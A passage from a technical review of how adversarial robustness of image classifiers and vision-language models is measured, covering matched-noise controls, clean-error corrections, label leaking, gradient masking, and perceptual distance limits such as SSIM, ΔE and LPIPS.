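Thirty-eight people then did the same task. Each photograph appeared for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flickering patterns that cut short further processing, and the participants chose between the two classes of the pair. Most did worse with the attack noise than with the flipped noise: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables. Veerabadran and colleagues, who report what appears to be the same experiment, estimate that the attack noise raised people's error rate by four to nine points compared with the flipped noise. The direction of the noise therefore had less than a tenth as much effect on people, even at a glance, as on the networks, whose accuracy it lowered by 72 to 89 points.

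Elsayed and colleagues included another test that doesn't depend on matching the noise. They showed people a picture of, say, an aeroplane, with noise aimed at one of two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog", and had them choose between the two. Ordinary damage to the picture would not favour the answer the noise was aimed at, yet people chose it more than half the time in all three groups.

### What flipping leaves uncontrolled

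Flipped noise has the attack's texture, but it no longer lines up with the picture. An attack may concentrate its changes on a cat's face, for example, while the flipped version puts them on the carpet. The attacked image would then be harder to recognise because the noise hides the face, even if nothing in the noise resembles a dog. Elsayed and colleagues informally noticed that their noise often disrupted the edges of objects, and a flipped pattern would miss most of those edges.

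Veerabadran and colleagues raise this objection to the experiment themselves. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still made more errors with the attack noise (13.5%) than with the flipped noise (8.9%). The researchers think hidden detail may explain some of the effect. In a later experiment, they flipped the noise from left to right instead, because the two sides of a photograph are usually more alike than its top and bottom. They also lowered the noise limit to between 2/255 and 16/255. Nearly 400 participants saw the attacked and flipped versions side by side and chose the one that looked more like the target class. Participants chose the attacked version five to seven percentage points more often than chance.

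In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) argues that the effects in the 2018 experiment are statistically significant but small, and that researchers still need to rule out other kinds of image damage, such as blur. The later experiment partly answers this criticism, although the effect on people remains small. If the attack merely made pictures less clear, people would have no obvious reason to find the result more like a particular class.

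The objection is weaker for networks when the direction part is as large as 72 to 89 points, since hiding a cat's face with noise of 32/255 could hardly account for all of that. Still, the name "direction part" is slightly generous, because it covers all the damage that the flipped control doesn't reproduce, including damage from noise that happens to fall on the most important parts of the picture.

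### Controls in recent studies

Matched-noise controls appear to be rare in current work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (Banerjee and Saifuddin, 2026) is an exception. It tests whether attacks harm answers to questions about relations ("Is the biscuit to the left of a banana?") more than answers to questions about single objects. The attack, PGD with ten steps and a limit of 4/255, made the model's internal description of the image as different as possible from that of the original image, without targeting any particular question.

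The table gives accuracy on the relation questions. The last three models are versions of LLaVA-1.5 whose image-reading part went through adversarial training.

| Model | Clean | Gaussian noise | PGD | Noise part | Direction part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.33% | 57.28% | 35.90% | 0.05 points | 21.38 points |
| Gemma-4 | 53.26% | 53.02% | 37.74% | 0.24 points | 15.28 points |
| SLADE | 57.39% | 57.36% | 48.15% | 0.03 points | 9.21 points |
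| FARE | 50.21% | 50.24% | 47.82% | −0.03 points | 2.42 points |
| TeCoA | 46.46% | 46.45% | 45.00% | 0.01 points | 1.45 points |

Noise had almost no effect on any of the five models, and FARE did slightly better with it, presumably by chance. The results for object questions were similar.

The noise control does not quite match the attack. Banerjee and Saifuddin used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half the limit, clipped to ±4/255, which gives a typical change of about 1.9/255. They give no such figure for PGD, but if it used the same fraction of its limit as in Zhao and colleagues' tests, its typical change was about 2.5/255, and it could have been as high as 4/255. The control was therefore probably too weak, which would make the part of the drop due to noise look smaller than it is. This hardly matters for LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma-4, because doubling such faint noise would be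 very unlikely to cause a drop of 15 or 20 points. It matters more for TeCoA, because its total drop is only about one and a half points, and even a small error in the part due to noise would noticeably change the share due to the attack's direction.

A study can also test noise and attacks without making them comparable. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, a 2025 paper on vision-language models, tests eight kinds of ordinary image damage, including Gaussian noise, at five levels of severity. It also defines five levels for each attack, based on settings such as the step size and the number of steps. Noise at level three need not change the image by the same amount as an attack at level three, so subtracting one result from the other would not isolate the part of the attack's effect that comes from its direction.

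*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) examines a defence that passes an attacked image through a diffusion model to try to remove the perturbation. The researchers found that this process moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean originals. When they repeated the measurement with random noise at the same limit of 8/255, the result was almost identical, so the direction computed by the attack could not be the reason.

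## Separating a defence's effect from changes in the test images

A matched-noise control shows how much of a drop in accuracy comes from ordinary noise. Results for defended models need a further correction, because these models usually make more mistakes than undefended ones even without an attack. If a study counts every wrong answer on an attacked image as a success for the attack, it includes those mistakes and makes the defence look weaker than it is.

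### Mistakes the model already made

Zhao and colleagues counted success in this way when they tried their attacks on published defences. They used 5,000 photographs that four undefended networks had all labelled correctly, so those networks started with no errors, but the defended models did not. Three of the defences work as follows:

- The adversarially trained network learned from PGD images with a limit of 8/255.
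- DiffPure adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which should remove the attack's noise as well.
- NRP passes the image through a network trained to turn attacked images back into clean ones.

DiffPure and NRP are purifiers, which clean an image before it is classified. The table gives the share of images misclassified under each defence. PI is related to momentum FGSM, GAP and CDA are generative attacks, and RFA computes its noise on an adversarially trained network.

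| Attack at 16/255 | Adversarial training | DiffPure | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean errors) | 22.2% | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| PGD | 22.1% | 13.1% | 78.9% |
| Momentum FGSM | 22.6% | 21.4% | 49.4% |
| PI | 22.8% | 20.4% | 93.3% |
| GAP | 21.7% | 16.8% | 2.0% |
| CDA | 26.0% | 62.0% | 3.9% |
| RFA | 62.0% | 69.4% | 21.0% |

The adversarially trained network is 77.8% accurate on clean images, so it misclassifies 22.2% of them without any attack. PGD's reported success rate against it is 22.1%, which is five photographs fewer, so the attack added no measurable error. DiffPure is 91.7% accurate on clean images, and PGD raised its error rate by 4.8 points, from 8.3% to 13.1%. PGD therefore did more harm to DiffPure, even though its reported success rate was higher against the adversarially trained network.

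Someone choosing a model might still prefer DiffPure because it labelled 86.9% of the PGD images correctly, compared with 77.9% for the adversarially trained network. Robust accuracy is the right figure for that choice, but the corrected figure is better for judging what the attack did.

To compare models with different clean accuracy, one can divide the added errors by the clean accuracy:

share of correct answers lost = (success rate − clean error rate) / clean accuracy.

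For DiffPure under PGD this is 4.8/91.7, or 5.2%. The formula is correct only if the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Otherwise, the subtraction gives only the net change. For example, PGD could have made 3% of the adversarially trained network's answers wrong and corrected 3.1%, which would be visible only in image-by-image records.

How errors are counted can also change how attacks compare with each other. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports one transfer test in two ways. The test used the iterative "least likely class" attack to make noise for one copy of Inception v3, then tried that noise on a second copy. The second copy mislabelled 32% of all the images, but only 13% of those that the first copy had labelled correctly when clean and wrongly under attack. Inception v3 mislabels about 22% of clean images, and (32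 − 22)/78 gives the same 13%, so clean errors explain the gap.

For FGSM the two counts were 52% and 56%. The filter also dropped the many images on which FGSM had failed to fool the first copy, which raised the figure. FGSM transferred 1.6 times as well as the iterative attack by one count and more than four times as well by the other.

A model with a corrected success rate of zero may still be vulnerable to other attacks. The PGD noise in Zhao and colleagues' test was generated on an ordinary ResNet-50, and such noise often has little effect on an adversarially trained network. At the same noise limit, RFA raised the adversarially trained network's error rate by 40 points.

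### Purifiers that remove one kind of noise

NRP's error rate ranges from 2.0% to 93.3%, depending on the attack. A study would report a robust accuracy of 98% if it tested NRP only against GAP, but less than 7% if it tested only against PI.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the noise each purifier learned to remove. NRP was trained on images from attacks that disturb a network's internal features, and these attacks tend to produce broad, smooth patterns. It removes similar patterns from generative attacks such as GAP and CDA but leaves much of the fine speckle from PGD and PI.

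DiffPure has roughly the opposite weakness, because it works with random noise that differs from pixel to pixel. As an invented example, suppose this noise has a typical size of 50 brightness steps. An attack's speckle of 16 steps up or down is hard to make out beneath it, and the diffusion model removes both. But averaged over a block of 10 by 10 pixels, the noise shrinks to about five steps. If the attack has made the whole block 16 steps brighter, that change is still visible, and the diffusion model is likely to treat it as part of the picture. In Zhao and colleagues' example pictures, NRP removes most of the CDA pattern, while DiffPure leaves much of it.

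Smoothness explains the general trend better than it explains individual results. DiffPure resisted GAP well, even though GAP is a generative attack like CDA. NRP did far worse against PI than against momentum FGSM, although Zhao and colleagues describe the two attacks' noise as similar.

NRP also made fewer mistakes on GAP images (2.0%) than on clean ones (9.8%). One possible reason is that it always removes something, which on a GAP image is the kind of pattern it was trained on but on a clean photograph may be real detail. The 2.0% is little evidence of how NRP would fare against an attacker who knew about it, because none of these attacks took the purifiers into account. Carlini and colleagues insist that a test must attack the whole defence, including any step that cleans the image.

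A defence's measured effect also depends on the perturbation limit. Zhao and colleagues tested three simpler defences that alter the image before classification, for example by shifting it or reducing its number of colours. PGD at 16/255 succeeded on at least 98% of images against each of them. They point out that such defences had worked in earlier tests with much smaller perturbations. PubDef, another defence they tested, was built for a limit of 4/255, and they warn that its results at 16/255 are not comparable with the original ones.

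### FGSM noise that gives away the label

Kurakin and colleagues found a case in which an attack made a model much more accurate, although attacks normally reduce accuracy. They trained Inception v3 on a mixture of clean and FGSM images and tested it on FGSM images. For comparison, they trained and tested another copy with a one-step attack that raises the probability of the least likely class.

| Attack in training and testing | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
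|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step, least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The test set has 50,000 photographs. The FGSM-trained model misclassified about 11,700 of them when they were clean and only about 5,650 with FGSM noise at 8/255.

A model trained on FGSM images can learn to identify the correct label from the noise, which Kurakin and colleagues call label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the noise depends on the label as well as the picture. For example, if a photograph could show a husky or a wolf, FGSM adds noise intended to make "husky" less likely if that is the label, and different noise if the label is "wolf". If the model learns which pattern goes with which label, it can classify the photograph correctly even when the picture alone is ambiguous.

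"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" counts a label as leaked if the model classifies an image correctly when the attack uses the true label but incorrectly when it doesn't. The paper reports 79 leaked labels among 10,000 digits, at a perturbation limit of 0.3, for the adversarially trained classifier from the original FGSM paper. Nobody had noticed the leak because the attack caused many more errors than that, so accuracy still fell.

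In their experiments, the effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because several steps produce more varied noise. They therefore advise against testing with FGSM that uses true labels and suggest using the model's predicted label instead. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) adds that models trained on PGD images do not show the effect.

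*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this. Its networks scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones even when the attack had no access to the true labels. The paper attributes this to the shape of the loss after one-step training, where a step that should raise the loss can lower it. Accuracy can also rise for a simpler reason. If a model wrongly calls a wolf a husky, an attack based on the predicted label pushes it away from "husky" and possibly towards "wolf". Higher accuracy under attack is thus a sign of a problem with the test, but it does not prove that the noise contains the label.

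### Gradients that point the wrong way

The copy of Inception v3 trained on the least likely class did not leak labels, and its 73.4% at 8/255 looks like real robustness. Exposure to noise alone does not explain this result. When Kurakin and colleagues compared training methods, a copy trained on random sign perturbations of the same size scored 35.0% on FGSM images at 8/255, compared with 37.9% for a copy with no adversarial training and 76.2% for one trained on the least likely class.

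But under the iterative version of the least likely class attack, the model's accuracy at 8/255 was 3.0%, hardly better than the 1.8% of an undefended model. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to gradient masking, in which a model's gradient is no longer a useful guide for an attack. Adversarial training on a one-step attack rewards a model for low loss on the images the attack produces. The model can achieve this by becoming robust, or by bending its loss sharply around each training image so that the gradient there points in a useless direction and the attack produces harmless noise.

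The defended network's gradients had an average size of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the undefended network, so it was not masking them by making them weak. However, its gradients were a poor guide to the loss further from the input. The one-step attack reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach on the defended network, compared with 19% on the undefended one.

Tramèr and colleagues avoided the masking with a small change to the attack. They used half the limit for a random step that moved each colour value up or down by 8/256, then computed the gradient and took a second step of 8/256. The table shows error rates for both versions of Inception v3.

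| Attack at 16/256 | Undefended | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, white-box | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Worst transfer attack | 51.2% | 40.8% |
| Two gradient steps, white-box | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

Subtracting clean errors does not help here. The added error is then 4.6 points for the one-step attack, which makes the defence look almost perfect, but the random step raises it to 42.8 points.

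The attack with a random step is stronger than the ordinary one-step attack even though it changes the image less, so extra noise cannot explain the difference. For about half the colour values, the random step and the gradient step should go in opposite directions and cancel. The other half change by the full limit. The average squared change is therefore about half that of the ordinary one-step attack, and the PSNR is about 3 dB higher.

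Noise computed on the defended model was also less harmful to other networks. It gave the undefended Inception v3 an error rate of 36.4%, compared with 43.8% for noise of the same size computed on Inception v4, another undefended network. So training had weakened the noise the attack produced as well as the model's response to it.

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training noise from other networks that were held fixed, so the model could not influence their gradients. One version of Inception v3 trained this way had an error rate of 43.3% under the white-box one-step attack, compared with 26.6% for the model in the table. But its worst error rate under transfer attacks was 33.4%, down from 40.8%. Testing only with the white-box one-step attack would therefore have given the wrong ranking of the two models for transfer attacks. The method did not make models robust to stronger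 white-box attacks, and their error rates under those attacks stayed similar.

Including the random step in training did not solve the problem either. A digit classifier trained that way had over 90% accuracy against the attack used in training and 18% against PGD with 20 steps. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, instead discourage masking by adding penalties to the training loss, and report results similar to those of the slower multi-step training.

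### Training on images whose content has changed

Images that no longer match their labels can distort training as well as testing. Addepalli and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with perturbation limits of 8/255 and 16/255. At 16/255, an attacked frog can look partly like a deer. Ordinary adversarial training still labels this image "frog", so the model has to ignore features that would help it recognise a real deer.

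The table shows results for ordinary PGD training and for TRADES, which trains a model to make similar predictions for the clean and attacked versions of an image. OA-AT is Addepalli and colleagues' own method. GAMA-PGD is a strong gradient attack, and Square is a random search that uses no gradients.

| Training method and limit | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA-PGD, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
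| PGD, 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% | 26.47% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% | 32.25% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% | 27.82% |
| TRADES, 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% | 18.87% |
| OA-AT, 16/255 | 80.24% | 50.88% | 22.73% | 31.16% |

With PGD training, the higher limit lowered clean accuracy by 16 points and raised accuracy under GAMA-PGD at 16/255 by 11 points. With TRADES, it made every score worse, including those at 16/255.

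OA-AT, short for oracle-aligned adversarial training, begins with a limit of 4/255 and raises it gradually to 16/255. Up to 12/255 it works much like other methods. After that it alternates between two kinds of attacked image:

- One attack tries to fool the model but pays a penalty for moving away from the original according to LPIPS, the score that compares a network's internal responses. This should produce images that keep their human label, and the model has to answer as it does for the clean version.
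- The other attack has no such penalty and may draw features of another class. Here the model's target is a mixture of its answer for the clean image and its answer for a strongly attacked one.

Suppose the model gives the clean frog a 90% chance of being a frog and 5% of being a deer, and gives the strongly attacked version 20% and 70%. If the clean answer has a weight of 0.8, the target is 76% frog and 18% deer. The model may thus admit that the picture looks a little like a deer. (The numbers are again invented.)

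OA-AT kept clean accuracy at about 80% and improved on the best earlier method at both perturbation limits. On a larger network, its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 58.04%, compared with 56.17% for AWP, a refinement of TRADES. At 16/255, under the stronger of two gradient-free attacks on each image, OA-AT scored 35.31% and AWP scored 30.87%. Their clean accuracy was nearly the same.

Label conflicts probably account for only part of the clean accuracy lost to a high training limit. AWP's clean accuracy fell to 71.63% when its limit was 16/255. Addepalli and colleagues also tested OA-AT without the LPIPS penalty and the mixed targets, the two parts that deal with changed content, and it scored 77.16%. Those parts therefore added about three points, and the rest of OA-AT's gain over AWP came from other differences, such as the gradual rise in the limit. A high limit may also prevent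 the model from using genuine features too faint to survive the attack, and relabelling images would not restore them.

Plain PGD training at 16/255 still beats OA-AT by four points under GAMA-PGD at that limit, despite its poor clean accuracy. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which counts "deer" as an error even when GAMA-PGD has made the image look convincingly like a deer. Under Square, whose noise usually doesn't change the label a person would give, the gap is only one point. That fits the explanation, but nobody labelled the images, so the size of the effect is unknown.

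For the same reason, Addepalli and colleagues prefer gradient-free attacks for judging robustness at 16/255. These attacks are also weaker, so OA-AT's higher score under Square than under GAMA-PGD could come from fewer invalid images or from a less effective search. As further evidence, they report that OA-AT's advantage over AWP grows on high-contrast images, where they judge that the content survives larger perturbations.

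### Checks that expose a faulty test

Carlini and colleagues list results that any sound test should produce. Several of the experiments above don't meet this standard, or break the related rule from Kurakin and colleagues that an attack should never help the model.

| What a sound test should show | A result that breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| Attacked images are no easier than clean ones | FGSM-trained Inception v3 is 76.6% accurate on clean images and 88.7% on attacked ones |
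| A higher limit makes the attack more successful | The accuracy of undefended Inception v3 under a one-step attack rises from 27.2% at 8/255 to 29.5% at 16/255 |
| White-box attacks beat transfer attacks | One-step-trained Inception v3 has 26.6% errors under a white-box attack and 40.8% under a transfer attack |
| More gradient steps do more harm | The same model has 58.3% errors after two gradient steps and 64.8% after a random step and one gradient step |

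A broken rule shows that the attack could be stronger, but a defence is not always the cause, since the model in the second row has no defence.

Researchers should check whether doubling the number of steps makes the attack more successful. If it does, the attack stopped too early. They should also combine the results of different attacks image by image. If two attacks each fool the model on 40% of the images, with no overlap, an attacker who can use both succeeds on 80%, and reporting only the better attack would understate the attacker's success rate by half.

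An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should succeed every time, if necessary by turning the image into one of another class. Removing the limit therefore tests whether the attack works. The resulting success rate should not count toward a robustness score, because this check deliberately accepts invalid images.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) notes that 13 defences published after the checklist turned out to have inflated scores, and it proposes automatic tests for six common faults. One fault was in the PGD code of the four most popular attack libraries, which returned the image from the last step even if only an earlier image had fooled the model. The paper also reports that AutoAttack returns the original photograph when it fails. A transfer test would then give the target model a clean image and count it as an attacked one.

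*Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) warns of an unfair comparison that was common at the time. A new defence might score 90% against existing attacks, while an older one scores 10% against an attack designed to break it. The 80-point difference mostly reflects how much effort went into attacking each defence.

### Why no defence survives a limit of 0.5

At a high enough limit, one can predict the result without running an attack. Colour values lie between 0 and 1, so none is more than 0.5 away from the middle value of 0.5. An attacker with a limit of 0.5 can therefore turn every photograph into the same plain grey picture. (An 8-bit file has no exact middle level, so there the limit has to be 128/255.)

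If all test images are identical, a model has nothing to tell them apart. Let p(k) be the share of test images in class k and q(k) the probability that the model answers k when it sees grey. Its accuracy is then

p(1)·q(1) + p(2)·q(2) + … ,

which cannot exceed the share of the most common class. On a test set with ten equally common classes that is 10%, however good the model is, and people would do no better. Carlini and colleagues conclude that a claim of higher accuracy at this limit must be wrong. The attack that produced it has missed a solution that needs no gradient at all.

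The same reasoning gives a weaker rule for lower limits. If two photographs of different classes differ by no more than 2ε at every colour value, an attacker can change both into the picture halfway between them, and a model that gives one fixed answer per image must get at least one of them wrong. At a limit of 15/255, an attacker can turn a photograph whose colour values all lie between 100 and 130 plain grey, or nearly so. This partly explains why low-contrast images lose their content at lower limits, as Addepalli and colleagues observed.

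Most images become unrecognisable at perturbation sizes well below 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Carlini and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.2 for most CIFAR-10 images, though people can often still read MNIST digits at 0.3. Between the usual 8/255 and these extremes, the argument that an attack could turn every image grey can't be used to tell model errors from invalid images.

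### When visible noise is a real threat

Some attacks matter even though people can see them. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter needs viewers to recognise the picture, but may not care if it looks grainy. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about malicious software, which has to keep working after the attacker alters it but need not resemble the original. Addepalli and colleagues train against perturbations of up to 16/255 because real attackers have no reason to stop at faint noise.

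A test at 8/255 can overstate a defence's robustness to such an attacker. The smaller OA-AT model is 50.88% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255 but 29.56% accurate under the combined gradient-free attacks at 16/255. If people can still name the objects at 16/255, the 21-point drop is a real weakness, even if the noise is visible.

For an image to count as valid, the changes to it then no longer need to be faint, but it must still serve the attacker's purpose. For the upload filter, researchers could show people a sample of the attacked images, at each limit and for each model, and count only those that viewers still recognise as the banned content. Bartoldson and colleagues' check of CIFAR-10 failures followed a similar principle. Researchers still need to subtract errors on clean images, and a matched-noise control is still useful. An attacker can exploit both a filter that fails on any grainy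 picture and one that fails only on computed noise, but the two need different repairs.

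## Perceptual distances and human tests as limits on an attack

A pixel limit is easy to enforce, but Sen and colleagues showed with their condition number that it is a poor guide to what people notice. To keep an attack faint, researchers can instead limit a perceptual distance, a computed score meant to predict how different two images look, or show the images to people and count only those that pass.

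### Structural similarity

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two images in small overlapping windows, often 11 pixels wide, and averages the results. For a window x in the original and the same window y in the altered image,

SSIM = [ (2·μx·μy + C1) / (μx² + μy² + C1) ] · [ (2·σxy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2) ].

Here μ is the average brightness of a window and σ² is its variance, which measures contrast. The covariance σxy is high if both windows get lighter and darker in the same places. C1 and C2 are constants that keep the fractions stable in dark or flat windows, usually about 6.5 and 58.5 when brightness runs from 0 to 255. The first fraction compares brightness, the second compares contrast and pattern, and identical windows score 1.

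Suppose an attack moves every pixel in a window up or down by eight steps, in a pattern unrelated to the picture. The average brightness and the covariance stay the same, but the variance rises by 8², or 64. The table gives the scores for a patch of sky (σ = 2) and a patch of foliage (σ = 30). The last row shows the effect of brightening every pixel in a mid-grey window by the same amount.

| Change to the window | 8 steps | 16 steps |
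|---|---|---|
| Speckle on sky | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Speckle on foliage | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Even brightening | 0.998 | 0.993 |

All three changes in a column have the same L-infinity and L2 size. SSIM separates them roughly as people do, because speckle is easier to see against sky than among leaves.

Many programs compute SSIM from brightness alone, which makes it a weak measure of colour changes. It also penalises some kinds of damage more than people do. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025), twelve people first noticed blur at an average SSIM of 0.915, random noise at 0.979 and a text watermark at 0.9998. A limit loose enough to allow all barely visible blur would also allow plainly visible noise.

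### Colour difference

ΔE measures how different two colours look. Its simplest version is the straight-line distance in CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances should look about equally large. A program first converts red, green and blue into three standard quantities X, Y and Z, each relative to white, and then computes

L* = 116·f(Y) − 16

a* = 500·( f(X) − f(Y) )

b* = 200·( f(Y) − f(Z) ).

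L* is lightness, a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. The function f is a cube root except for very dark colours. Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020), in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, give the example of a pure blue. Adding 51 steps of red to it gives a ΔE of 3.04, while adding 51 steps of green gives 17.23, even though the two changes are the same size under a pixel limit.

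ΔE compares each pixel only with its counterpart, so it does not measure the pattern the changes form. This is why momentum FGSM and the smoother RFA attack had almost the same colour difference in Zhao and colleagues' measurements, despite very different SSIM scores. Newer formulas such as CIEDE2000 correct some errors of CIELAB, but Bassett and colleagues avoid them because they make the attack harder to compute.

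### Comparing a network's internal features

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares what happens inside a trained network when it processes each image. The network is often AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run both images through the network and record the outputs of several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the outputs to a total length of one, so that only the mix of features counts.
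3. Divide by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join everything into one long list φ for each image and take the straight-line distance between the two lists.

The original version also weights the features to fit a collection of human judgements. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) omits the weights because the distance follows human judgements well without them.

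Early layers of such networks respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers respond to textures and parts of objects. LPIPS can therefore register a change of pattern that ΔE does not measure and a change of colour that SSIM may miss. Laidlaw and colleagues compared pixel noise, recolouring, compression damage and slight warping. Attacks that people noticed at about the same rate had similar LPIPS distances, but their L2 and L-infinity sizes varied widely. The drawback is that an LPIPS value, unlike a pixel limit, has no plain meaning, and a value such as 0.5 can be interpreted only for a particular network and version.

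### How a distance becomes a limit

An attack under any of these distances solves the same problem as PGD:

maximise L(x') while d(x, x') stays at or below a chosen bound.

With a pixel limit, the second condition is trivial to enforce, because the attack just cuts back any value that has moved too far. The images within a given LPIPS distance form no such simple shape. Laidlaw and colleagues offer two ways around this. Their perceptual version of PGD estimates how the network's features respond to small changes, takes a step that is small in those terms, and pulls the image back if it ends up outside the bound. Their second attack, LPA, maximises

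L(x') − λ · max( 0, d(x, x') − bound ).

The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows outside it. If the image is still outside the bound when a round ends, the attack starts another round with λ ten times as large. A final correction moves any image still outside the bound back inside it.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a faster version of the attack without the correction for training, where occasionally exceeding the distance limit does little harm, but they rule this version out for evaluation. A penalty discourages large distances but does not prevent them, so a study that relies on one should measure the distance of every finished image.

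Addepalli and colleagues looked for the smallest weight on the LPIPS penalty in their training method that preserved the images' original content, and chose 1. In their examples, the penalised attack differs most clearly from ordinary PGD at 24/255 and 32/255, where PGD adds features of other classes while the penalised attack keeps the image close to the original.

### Steering noise away from where people see it

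A simpler method keeps a pixel limit but varies it across the picture. Göpfert and colleagues compute the entropy of the grey values around each pixel, which is low in clear sky and high in foliage. Their attack does not change pixels below a certain entropy. Their participants overlooked noise more often when it stayed in complex regions.

When an attack confines its noise to part of an image, the pixels there must change more. In one demonstration, Göpfert and colleagues used maps that reduced the total strength of each step to 43%, 14% and 4% of the full amount. The attack then needed 14, 17 and 86 steps, respectively, to make the model 99% certain of the wrong class.

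Bassett and colleagues use both texture and colour to limit the attack. An edge detector sets how far each pixel may move, and the attack computes its changes in CIELAB, so the limit applies to ΔE. On a photograph of a dog on grass, the attack changed the grass mostly in red. The grass contained little red, and a large numerical change in it is hard to see there. FGSM noise on the same photograph was not concentrated in red.

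The combined method fooled Inception v3 on 91 of 100 photographs, while iterated FGSM fooled it on all 100. On one photograph of a tank, the combined method reduced the sum of all changes from 1,621 to 1,186 but raised the L2 size from 3.98 to 4.45. Bassett and colleagues judge the steered noise harder to see. By that judgment, L2 would rank these two images in the wrong order. They used no human raters, relying instead on their own inspection and on NIMA, a network that predicts how people would rate a picture's quality rather than whether they would notice a change.

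### The LPIPS threat model and its human test

A threat model specifies what an attacker may do. Laidlaw and colleagues start from an ideal model that allows every change people cannot notice, with a visibility threshold that may differ from image to image. Nobody can compute this threat model, so they substitute a fixed bound on LPIPS. The resulting threat model covers most successful L2 and warping attacks and many images that neither of those attacks can produce.

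To test the substitution, they showed people pairs of photographs online. Each pair consisted of an original from a 100-class subset of ImageNet and an attacked version. One image appeared for a second, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the other image for a second, and participants said whether the two were the same. The study covered seven attacks at three strengths each:

- L-infinity noise and L2 noise
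- changes to the image's JPEG compression data
- warping
- recolouring
- the two LPIPS attacks.

It collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Participants called only 4.1% of identical pairs different, so they were rarely guessing.

The share of "different" answers people gave for an attack correlated with its average AlexNet LPIPS at r = 0.94. The correlation was slightly weaker with ResNet-50 features. Even distances from an untrained network matched people's answers better than L2 did, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from comparing patterns at several scales rather than from what the network has learned about objects.

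The 0.94 figure describes averages over attacks. It shows that LPIPS can distinguish a generally visible attack from a generally faint one, but averaging hides the errors for individual photographs, which may be much larger. Those errors matter because a limit applies to each image separately.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained models on LPIPS-limited attacks. The table gives accuracy on the 100-class subset, with every attack at its medium strength. The "all five" column counts an image only if the model withstands all five attacks that don't use LPIPS.

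| Training | Clean | L-infinity attack | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity attacks | 81.7% | 55.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 attacks | 75.3% | 46.1% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS-limited attacks | 72.6% | 45.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

A model can score well under a pixel limit and still be vulnerable to other attacks. The model in the second row withstands L-infinity noise on more than half the images, but hardly any image survives all five attacks. LPIPS training protects against a wider range of attacks, but clean accuracy is nine points lower than with L-infinity training.

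The last column is harder to interpret. Accuracy near zero could mean that every model is seriously vulnerable to faint changes, or that some LPA images no longer fit their labels. The participants judged whether two images looked the same and did not identify what the images showed. Attacks on robust models tend to add features of other classes, so people would have to label the LPA images to find out how many are invalid.

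### Ratings of six gradient attacks

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected ratings of the kind of noise that most robustness tests use. They attacked Inception v3 on twelve ImageNet photographs with six gradient methods, including FGSM and PGD, at five strengths each. Eighteen people in a laboratory rated the 360 results, each shown to the right of the original, from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible").

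The table gives two correlations between the scores and the average ratings. The first depends on how closely the scores follow a fitted curve, and the second only on whether the scores and ratings rank the images in the same order. MAD is a measure designed to treat faint and obvious damage differently.

| Measure | Curve fit | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
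| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L-infinity | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that pixel distances are unsuitable and that established image measures should replace them. This is convincing for L-infinity, since a single strongly changed value sets the score even when the rest of the image is clean. Their case against L2 is weak. All the images had the same dimensions, so PSNR is L2 on another scale and must rank them identically, as the second column confirms. PSNR's lead over L2 in the first column comes from the curve fitting. When the measures are compared by how they rank the images, L2 beats SSIM and is second only to MAD.

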